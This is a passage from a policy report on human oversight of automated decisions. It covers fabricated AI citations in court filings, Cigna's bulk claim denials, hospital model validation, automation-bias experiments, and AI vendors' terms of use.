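The number of recorded cases grew for three years while courts were fining lawyers, but this does not show that fines fail, because lawyers and litigants were also using AI far more. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that courts receive 10,000 AI-assisted filings in one year and catch a fabricated citation in 1% of them, or 100 filings. Three years later they receive 100,000 such filings and catch one in 0.4%, or 400 filings. The count has quadrupled, even though the share of filings with a caught fabrication has fallen by 60%.

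Nobody knows how many court filings are written with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The estimate is sensitive to method, since one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, compares about 955 documented cases of hallucination with roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, or one in 42,000. The 40 million include many cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 leave out any fakes that nobody noticed.

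The quarterly count has recently begun to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter. These figures will rise somewhat as Charlotin finds older decisions. The list grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 of those must date from earlier quarters, since the fourth quarter had only 117 cases in total. Additions on that scale would narrow the decline but probably not erase it.

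Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, which would reduce the number of fakes even if no lawyer checked anything. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It found that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 with newer models, and many lawyers now use tools that can look up real cases. Sanctions may also have helped, but finding out would require comparing similar lawyers in strict and lenient courts.

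Some judges have concluded that light penalties do not deter. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) cites a federal court in Indiana that imposed a heavier sanction for this reason, and describes sanctions as reactive and uneven. But judges' experience is a poor guide to deterrence, because they see the careless lawyers and not the ones who read about an earlier fine and checked their citations.

### The other side as a back-checker

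In a court case, the opposing lawyer reads the brief independently and wants to find something wrong with it, a kind of check that Gujarat's pollution board had to pay for. Judges have begun to reward this work. A federal judge in New York ended a case in the other side's favor because a lawyer had filed false AI citations, and ordered that lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In a California appeal described in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), the opponents missed the fake citations. The court punished the lawyer who had filed them but refused to award the opponents any money, because they had not alerted it.

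Checking whether a cited case exists costs almost nothing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that does this, and a version for developers that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on file. A sole practitioner can therefore run nearly the same check as a large firm. People without a lawyer could also use the tool, but many do not know that AI invents cases.

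Other errors take more work to find. AI can cite a real case for a point the case does not support, which a lawyer discovers only by reading the case. It can rely on a decision that a higher court has overturned, which lawyers usually detect with a paid service. It can also concede an argument that the client did not need to give up, which only a lawyer who knows the case will notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. The count may therefore be falling partly because errors that anyone can look up are giving way to errors that courts seldom catch.

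People who check machine output cannot catch every error by looking it up. In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked it for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement, one that would achieve the highest sentence. No database records whether the mother felt what Copilot wrote. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a statement in this way, but it left the four-year sentence in place.

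Training and policies do not guarantee that anyone checks the output properly either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When told that quotations in a filing did not exist, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but did not correct the faulty description of the decisions. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalize the firm. A similar outcome under the EU AI Act would worry the overseer more than the employer, even though the employer decides how much time the overseer has.

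### Few bans on AI in legal work

Most institutions require people to check AI output, though fear of sanctions could have led courts and firms to forbid AI altogether, and a few have. Florida now makes filers verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), and California's State Bar and Texas have proposed similar rules. The Fifth Circuit considered a special certificate for AI use and decided against it. By contrast, Michael Newman, a federal trial judge in Ohio, barred parties from using AI to prepare filings, except for ordinary search engines. Some law schools, including Berkeley's, bar AI for most coursework.

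AI use has meanwhile kept growing. In a 2026 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates, students working at law firms between academic years, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Few lawyers, then, seem to over-restrict AI to protect themselves. They can remove most of the risk of a fake citation in minutes, so they have little reason to give up the time AI saves them. Banks have no similarly quick way to check a money transmitter they have doubts about.

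### Cigna's doctors and 300,000 denials

In many American states, a health insurer may not refuse a claim on medical grounds until a doctor has reviewed it. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and the insurer's coverage policy and to apply medical judgement. The duty is an old form of human oversight, in which a qualified person checks an insurer's cost controls before they affect a patient.

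In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this duty. Cigna's system, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), used software to compare each claim with a list of tests and procedures that the company accepted for particular illnesses, and flagged any mismatch. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening a patient's file, taking about ten seconds to sign 50.

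Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. The doctors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared cases.

Cigna's savings depended on not reviewing claims properly. According to former executives, a conventional denial, in which a nurse and a doctor look at the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests on the list cost about as much, so Cigna had previously paid for them without a review. In 2014 it estimated that adding a nerve test to the list, which it went on to do, would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Even at $200 each, proper reviews would have cost about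 $3.6 million, more than the saving.

The cost of a real review thus protected patients, because it made small claims not worth contesting. Batch signing removed that protection, though the doctor's name stayed on the letter. The doctors may have met the formal requirement, but they did not affect the result. Their role was much like that of the Uber reviewers, which an Amsterdam court found hardly more than symbolic.

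Cigna called this reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, the company added that the process "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". It also said that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim.

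Cigna has a point about the technology. Matching codes against a list is much simpler than what people now usually call AI, and PxDx is better evidence about people who review in name only than about AI's mistakes. Its argument about payment is weaker. A former executive told ProPublica that Cigna had been paying these claims before it had the system, and Cigna acknowledged in a presentation that denying the nerve test could increase patients' costs.

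### How many of the denials were wrong

A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot tell whether it is wrong to deny it. Many of the denials may still have been correct. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx, said it identified claims that the company had a right to deny, and ProPublica did not have an error rate for the denials.

One wrong denial came to light because the patient was a doctor. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

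Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Across the industry, customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that insurers issued in 2021, according to federal data cited by PBS. If a fifth of the 300,000 PxDx denials were wrong (an invented figure) and 5% of those patients appealed, 57,000 wrong denials would have stood unchallenged.

In a letter to Cigna about PxDx, a member of Congress noted that about 80% of the company's contested refusals to authorise treatment in advance were overturned, ProPublica reported. The figure is a warning sign but not an estimate for PxDx, because it covers a different kind of decision and patients are more likely to contest a denial that looks wrong.

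### The lawsuit three years on

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that its plans promised a decision by a medical director and that state law required a competent doctor to make it. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the federal trial court first had to establish whom Cigna's PxDx system had affected. Cigna produced a declaration that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had received none. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so the court held that they could not challenge the use of PxDx.

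A fourth plaintiff had received a letter that mentioned PxDx but said he learned of the practice only from ProPublica's article. Patients at least know that the insurer refused to pay, while most rejected job applicants know less than that about the software that ranked them. But the case depends on how long the doctor spent on the decision, which patients still cannot see.

The court allowed a claim to proceed that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members by handing medical decisions to an algorithm, according to MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025). It dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits but let the plaintiffs try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

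By August 2026 two of the original plaintiffs were still pursuing the case, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed March 2027 as the end of arguments over whether the plaintiffs may represent other patients. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. More than three years after the first suit, no court has decided whether signing denials in bulk was lawful.

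### California's Physicians Make Decisions Act

California responded with SB 1120, a law in force since 1 January 2025. Clearpol's *California SNF AI Rules in Effect Since Jan 1, 2025*, a guide for nursing homes, explains that an algorithm may recommend a denial on medical grounds, but only a licensed physician or another competent professional may make that decision. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* adds that insurers must periodically review the outcomes of AI-driven decisions, that the tools are subject to audits, and that wilful violations can lead to large penalties.

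The central rule is not really new. The patients who sued Cigna in 2023 argued that an earlier version of the same section of California's health code already required a competent physician to make such denials. SB 1120 mainly adds rules about the software. It sets no minimum time for a review, so an insurer could argue that a doctor who approves 50 recommendations in ten seconds has made 50 decisions. The periodic reviews and audits look more promising because they could reveal a tool whose recommendations doctors never reject, provided that regulators ask for the rejection rate.

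Nobody appears to have measured what SB 1120 has changed. Clearpol believes that most independent nursing homes do not use it to contest denials, but offers no data. Some figures may come from another California law, SB 306, which requires insurers to report by 31 December 2026 how often they approve each service that needs authorisation in advance (Molina Healthcare, 2025). These figures will not measure how carefully a doctor looked at a refusal, and they exclude claims that an insurer refuses after treatment, as Cigna did with PxDx. Without comparable figures from before 2025, they also cannot show whether SB 1120 made a difference.

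SB 306 removes checks that seldom change the outcome, instead of asking doctors to perform them more carefully. Regulators will list the services that insurers approve at least 90% of the time, and from 2028 at the latest insurers may no longer require advance authorisation for those services.

### Hospitals that test models on their own patients

Hospitals use predictive models for tasks such as warning staff that a patient is getting worse or identifying people who need follow-up care. A model that works where its developer built it can fail elsewhere, because patients and record-keeping differ. A hospital can test whether the model works for its own patients by running it on past records and comparing the predictions with what happened. It can check for bias by repeating the comparison for each group of patients.

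Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Epic supplies electronic health records. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. A nurse handling one alert at a time could hardly have discovered either figure. Epic has since revised the model.

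*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, Health Affairs, 2025) used a 2023 national hospital survey to measure how common such tests are. It found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of these used models from the company that supplied their health records system. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and only 44% had tested them for bias.

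Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed their own models. The survey cannot show that money was the reason, but testing takes analysts, and a small hospital may not have any. The hospitals least able to test often depend entirely on a supplier's product, and they also know the least about how it works.

Later figures look better. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024*, the federal office for health information technology reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% checked it again after introducing it. The two analyses may define evaluation differently, so some of the improvement since 2023 may not be real. Both rely on self-reports by hospitals, and neither shows what a hospital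 did when a model failed its test.

Federal law has also put a duty on the users of clinical tools. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. From May 2025, the rule required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. A federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025, but the ruling did not concern clinical tools.

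The duty to identify tools does not cover every tool that works badly for some patients, since a model can work badly for Black patients without using race as an input. The rule does not require a hospital to test a tool on its own patients. When the department judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it may consider the hospital's size and resources. This is fair to a rural hospital with no data analyst, but its patients get less protection than patients in a large city.

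### Cost, visibility and the gain from speed

| | Lawyers' citations | Insurers' denials | Hospitals' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | Free and quick for a case's existence, slower for its meaning | A few hundred dollars per claim | Analysts' time for each model, and again when it changes |
| Who can find a missed error | The opponent and the judge | The patient, who seldom appeals | Almost nobody who lacks the hospital's data |
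| Who gains from speed | The lawyer, until someone notices | The insurer, which saves on reviews and on claims | The hospital, which also bears part of the cost of errors |

Insurers have the capacity to review claims properly. Cigna employed qualified doctors and tracked their work closely, so more training or a larger budget would not have made them open the files. The company profited from each uncontested denial, and a real review could only reduce that profit. Hospitals have much less to gain from a model that misses sepsis, and a lack of money and expertise is a more plausible obstacle for them. A fine might make an insurer review claims properly, but it could also lead a small hospital to switch off a useful model or just sign a form saying it had tested the model.

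The overseer of a hiring tool is more like Cigna's doctors than like a lawyer. The employer gains from speed, reviewing an application properly takes more effort than clicking, and no opponent checks the rankings for mistakes. An insurer's patients at least get a letter and a right to appeal, and an outside doctor reviewed van Terheyden's case. Employers could offer rejected applicants something similar, but if applicants appeal as rarely as patients do, most errors will go unnoticed unless someone also checks a random sample of the rejections.

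The lawyers' example suggests that deployers that lack capacity could share the work. One non-profit built a citation checker that every small law firm can use. A hospital can't look up whether a model works for its patients the way a lawyer can look up a citation, but a group of small hospitals could pay for one team of analysts to test the same supplier's model at each of them. The team would have to report each hospital's results separately, because a model that performs well on the pooled data could still fail at the hospital whose patients differ most from the rest.

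## Experiments on people assigned to check AI

An employer that cannot test its ranking tool will depend mostly on the person it assigns to check it. Experiments can measure how many errors such a person catches, because researchers plant the errors or compare each choice with a known result.

### Students with an unreliable aid

Much of the research on automation bias comes from aviation. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce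 six and gave wrong instructions for six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although instruments on the same screen contradicted it. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions. On average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Telling an overseer that the software makes mistakes may therefore change little.

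The aid still improved the students' total score, because it was right about the other 88 events. An employer could similarly be better off with good software and an inattentive overseer than with no software. But the students did badly at noticing when the aid was wrong, which is the job the EU AI Act gives an overseer.

Skitka also tested students in pairs. Pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as students working alone. This is discouraging for the Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match, although the students worked side by side and the Act requires the two people to verify the match separately. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed, but not the number of events they missed.

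### When being answerable helps

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of both kinds of error. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reported a similar result from simulated combat, in which 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid misidentified more targets, but the difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

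In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable, by contrast, had no significant effect on how they performed in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same pattern among both students and pilots. This is only a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already know that their passengers' lives depend on them, so a researcher's questions may add little to their sense of responsibility. If experienced recruiters resemble pilots, a legal duty will not make them much more careful.

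Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability weakens biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. People think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if they do not know what their audience thinks, and if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgement. Most accountability does not meet these conditions. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability nearly always influences decisions, "but it's not always good".

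People who know their audience's opinion can save effort by adopting it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons they were right. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, apply this to intelligence analysts, whose managers can push them towards self-criticism or self-justification depending on whom the analysts answer to and for what.

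Timing also matters for the overseer of a ranking tool. If the employer waits until Friday to ask for reasons for the week's approvals, the overseer has already made those decisions and will probably defend them. If the overseer knows on Monday that an outside recruiter will reread a random tenth of the applications, but doesn't know what that recruiter will think, the best way to prepare is to read the applications properly.

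An overseer who answers only to the employer usually knows that the employer wants quick approvals. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with the staff of several advertising agencies, found that accountability can then lead people to emphasise whatever is acceptable to those they answer to, rather than the most accurate information. Accountability also made the staff more confident, whether or not they were right.

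### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy to make twelve choices, each between two applicants. The recruiters had to hire people who would solve many sums in five minutes, and the lenders had to lend to people who would pay back a large amount. The applicants were real people who had already done these tasks, so the researchers knew how each choice would turn out.

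About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades and recommendations from a "fair" AI, which did not use the applicants' gender or nationality. The rest saw the same from a generic AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, rated it no less fair, and gained nothing from either.

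| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment by the applicants lenders chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repayment by the applicants the AI recommended | | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved by the applicants recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicants the AI recommended | | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The professionals would have done about as well by choosing at random. However, the table probably overstates the AI's performance. The researchers trained their models on data from the same 528 applicants and had no separate test set, so the recommendations might have been less useful with new applicants. The professionals also earned only about €4 to €6 from the applicants they picked, and a recruiter filling a real post would have much more to lose.

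Without an AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The generic AI moved their choices towards men and further towards Germans. Two accounts of the experiment describe the effect on women differently. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the generic AI turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. In the detailed analysis in the 2025 report, the generic AI reduced the discrimination against men, and reversed it among male professionals. In both accounts, the fair AI reduced the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

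Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination, and that the main problem was algorithm aversion (a tendency to reject a machine's advice) rather than automation bias. The professionals often ignored the generic AI, so it probably caused less discrimination than it would have alone. But they ignored the fair AI just as often. In the first section's terms, they objected readily but had little sensitivity. This is closer to defensive over-restriction than to real scrutiny, even though they had nobody to fear.

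The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted more guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. Without that feedback, people can hardly learn which of the AI's recommendations to distrust.

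### Advice that people do follow

In an American hiring experiment, people followed the AI much more closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that University of Washington researchers asked participants to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and details such as names hinted at their race. Participants first chose without an AI and then with AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations.

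The American and European experiments had different results on how closely people follow an AI. An overseer's job is to accept fair advice and reject biased advice, but people did not reliably do this in either case.

Expertise does not solve the problem either. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong recommendations from software made radiologists significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research that found that public officials trust an AI's recommendation if it confirms their own professional judgement. Such officials will catch errors that look odd but miss those that fit their own mistaken beliefs. If a caseworker and a fraud-detection system both treat frequent house moves as a sign of fraud, the caseworker's review adds no protection for people who move often.

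### A reviewer with 1,000 decisions a day

An overseer with some ability to spot errors can still add more errors than they remove. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, about 29 seconds each, and 20 of them are wrong. The reviewer catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the sound decisions. This corrects 6 decisions and spoils 49, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 63.

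The numbers are invented but plausible. Skitka's students, who had accurate instruments to check against, rejected about a third of the wrong instructions they received. Twenty-nine seconds is also far longer than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on a claim. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), the law and policy scholar Ben Green names tight schedules and large caseloads as reasons human oversight does not always work.

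The reviewer in the example is not guessing. A wrong decision is six times as likely as a sound one to be overturned, and d′, the sensitivity index, is about 1.1. The trouble is that sound decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, H the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns and F the share of sound ones, then review reduces the number of errors only when

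eH > (1 − e)F.

With H at 30% and F at 5%, this reviewer helps only if the system is wrong more than one time in seven. If the system is wrong only 2% of the time, F has to be below about 0.6% for the reviewer to help, so the reviewer can spoil no more than six correct decisions a day. The same reviewer does more harm as the system becomes more accurate. This also applies to people who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time.

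Counting errors treats them as equally harmful, which they may not be. The review is still worthwhile if a wrong decision left uncorrected does more than about eight times as much harm as a sound decision that the reviewer wrongly changes (49 divided by 6). That could be true if the software's error sends a patient home who should have stayed, while the reviewer's error leads to an unnecessary second examination that takes an hour. It is less likely in hiring, where both kinds of error put a weaker applicant ahead of a stronger one.

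### Green's argument against relying on overseers

Green thinks that laws should stop relying on human oversight as a remedy for the harms of algorithms. For Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the evidence is a survey of 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 are proposed or enacted laws, eight give official guidance, and ten concern two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States. The argument has six steps:

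1. The policies allow governments to use algorithms in serious decisions as long as a person oversees them.
2. This protects the public only if that person can notice mistakes and bias, and can use judgement where the algorithm's rules do not fit.
3. Most research suggests that people cannot do these things reliably.
4. The requirement therefore gives little protection.
5. It nevertheless makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies can adopt flawed tools without having to deal with the flaws.
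6. Because a person formally makes the decision, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame that person when something goes wrong.

The experiments largely support the third step, but "cannot" doesn't hold for every arrangement. Students held accountable for their accuracy made fewer errors, and training reduced one kind of error. The evidence shows people usually oversee software badly under ordinary conditions. A law could in principle require better conditions, although Article 26 mostly doesn't.

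The fifth step is harder to test, because nobody knows which algorithms agencies would have rejected if they couldn't point to a human overseer. It also depends on the law. The General Data Protection Regulation's limits on solely automated decisions leave the kind of loophole that Green describes, although the Amsterdam court narrowed it in the Uber case. The European Commission's draft guidelines leave no such loophole in the AI Act's high-risk classification.

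Green proposes a two-stage process for government use of algorithms. An agency first has to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans and that it improves their decisions. The public then has to be able to review the explanation, and the agency may use the algorithm only with democratic approval. Green does not want governments to ban algorithms altogether, or to abandon human oversight and leave decisions to them, but argues that no amount of oversight makes an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy.

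### The moral crumple zone

The sixth step of the argument, about blame, resembles an idea from the study of accidents. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a person in a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

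One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* reported on its front page that the accident was mainly due to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that others had designed the control room, cut corners on testing valves and tolerated a filter that kept clogging.

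In a more recent case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. The company had put a safety driver at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, it was the safety driver who faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

A recruiter who oversees hiring software could end up in the same position as the operators. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist does not know whom the software left out, just as the operators did not know how much water they had. If a rejected applicant later proves discrimination, the employer can show that the recruiter signed every shortlist.

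Elish picked cases that illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame. In other cases, the organisation has taken the blame. Cigna's patients sued the insurer, not the doctors who signed the denials, and regulators have fined banks far more than any compliance officer could pay. The AI Act's fines for breaching Article 26 also fall on the deployer. But Article 26 does not stop an employer from disciplining the overseer afterwards. And in the case of the law firm with an AI policy, the court fined the lawyer, not the firm.

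The crumple zone also limits what accountability can achieve. Accountability helped the students because their instruments showed the right answer. People who cannot find the right answer can respond to the threat of blame only by objecting more often or keeping better records, and neither makes the software's output more accurate.

### Better conditions for the overseer

Researchers who are more hopeful than Green say oversight often fails because organisations design the job badly. For Gaube and colleagues, effective oversight depends partly on the time, resources and responsibilities an organisation gives its overseers. Changing the task can make a large difference to the reviewer with 1,000 decisions. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of reviewing them.

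| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Sound decisions spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| One reviewer, all 1,000 cases, 29 seconds each | 6 | 49 | 63 |
| One reviewer, the 100 most doubtful cases, nearly 5 minutes each | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| All cases, with a second reviewer deciding the 55 disputed ones | 6 | 2 | 17 |

The third row assumes that the software can indicate where it is least certain, that 12 of the 20 errors are among those 100 cases, and that a reviewer with five minutes catches 70% of them. This review takes no more working time than the first. But nobody looks at the other 900 cases, where the software is confident and sometimes wrong, so the employer would also need to check a random sample of those. The last row assumes that the second reviewer is right 95% of the time. At ten minutes a case, this takes another nine hours of work. If the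 second reviewer were right only 90% of the time, 19 or 20 errors would remain, and the extra nine hours would achieve almost nothing.

Training is of limited help against automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users because misunderstanding a system's limits contributes significantly to incidents of harm. But in its comparison of Airbus and Boeing, it also notes that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Hiding the software's score until the recruiter has recorded a first opinion might help more than a training course. This would take longer, and the recruiter would then have an opinion to defend, so an employer should test it before relying on it.

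The European interviews suggest that giving overseers authority takes more than a written power to override. Professionals who see themselves as representing their employer will not use that power against the employer's wishes. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidance on when to override, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. An overseer could use such data to show a manager that most of last month's overrides were right, which would justify them much better than citing the job description.

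Some errors show up only across many cases. If a hiring tool ranks nurses trained abroad ten places too low on average, a recruiter who reads applications one at a time cannot see the error, but someone who looks at a month of rankings can. Gaube and colleagues therefore put longer-term monitoring across many cases in a separate, systemic layer of oversight. They also add a compliance layer, in which people enforce legal and contractual obligations. In a hospital, for example, a compliance officer could use patient reports to insist that the model be retrained.

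This reduces the disagreement with Green, who uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular decision. Both sides want someone to examine the whole arrangement. They differ mainly on whether an algorithm can be used before anyone has evidence that the arrangement works. Green would not let an agency start using it, while the AI Act lets a deployer start once it has assigned a competent person to oversee it.

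Most private employers have no public body that could approve their software, but they could run their own trials to get the evidence Green demands. An employer could give some recruiters the ranking tool and others only the applications, plant the same errors in both sets, and compare the shortlists. The comparison matters because unaided recruiters also make mistakes. In the European experiment, professionals without an AI chose no better than chance and favoured applicants of their own nationality, so removing the software would not have made their decisions fair.

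## AI companies' contract terms and the supervision of AI agents

Companies that develop commercial AI models require oversight in their terms of use, so an employer that builds its ranking tool on one of these models takes on that duty well before the EU's deployer duties apply. The companies can cut off a customer that ignores the requirement.

### What four companies require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed terms, which cover recommendations from its model, Claude, in eleven high-risk areas. Before a customer acts on such a recommendation or passes it on as advice, someone with the authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one. The customer must also tell the people affected that AI was involved. Employment is one of the eleven areas and includes screening, ranking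 and rejecting candidates.

In 2025 Anthropic required human review only for output shown to consumers, which left out dealings between businesses. The current requirement, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, applies to anyone who uses the model for a high-risk recommendation.

Some decisions need no review if they are wholly favourable to the person concerned. For example, an insurer may let Claude approve and pay a claim, but needs a qualified person to refuse one. This exemption reverses the incentive at Cigna, where refusing a small claim was cheaper than paying it. It does not cover hiring, where favouring one applicant usually means rejecting another.

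OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a similar one-sentence rule. Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers (April 2025 version) requires them also to test their applications continuously and give users a way to report problems. A Google help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, explains what happens to customers who break Google's rules.

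| Company | Human role required | Decisions covered | Consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A qualified person reviews the output first and can change it | Advice and decisions in eleven areas, except some favourable ones | Warning, limits on use, suspension or termination |
| OpenAI | "Human review" | Actions that materially affect rights, safety or access to services | Loss of access or other penalties, with an appeal |
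| Google | "Human supervision" | Decisions that materially harm individual rights | Notification, then possible restrictions for repeated breaches, with an appeal |
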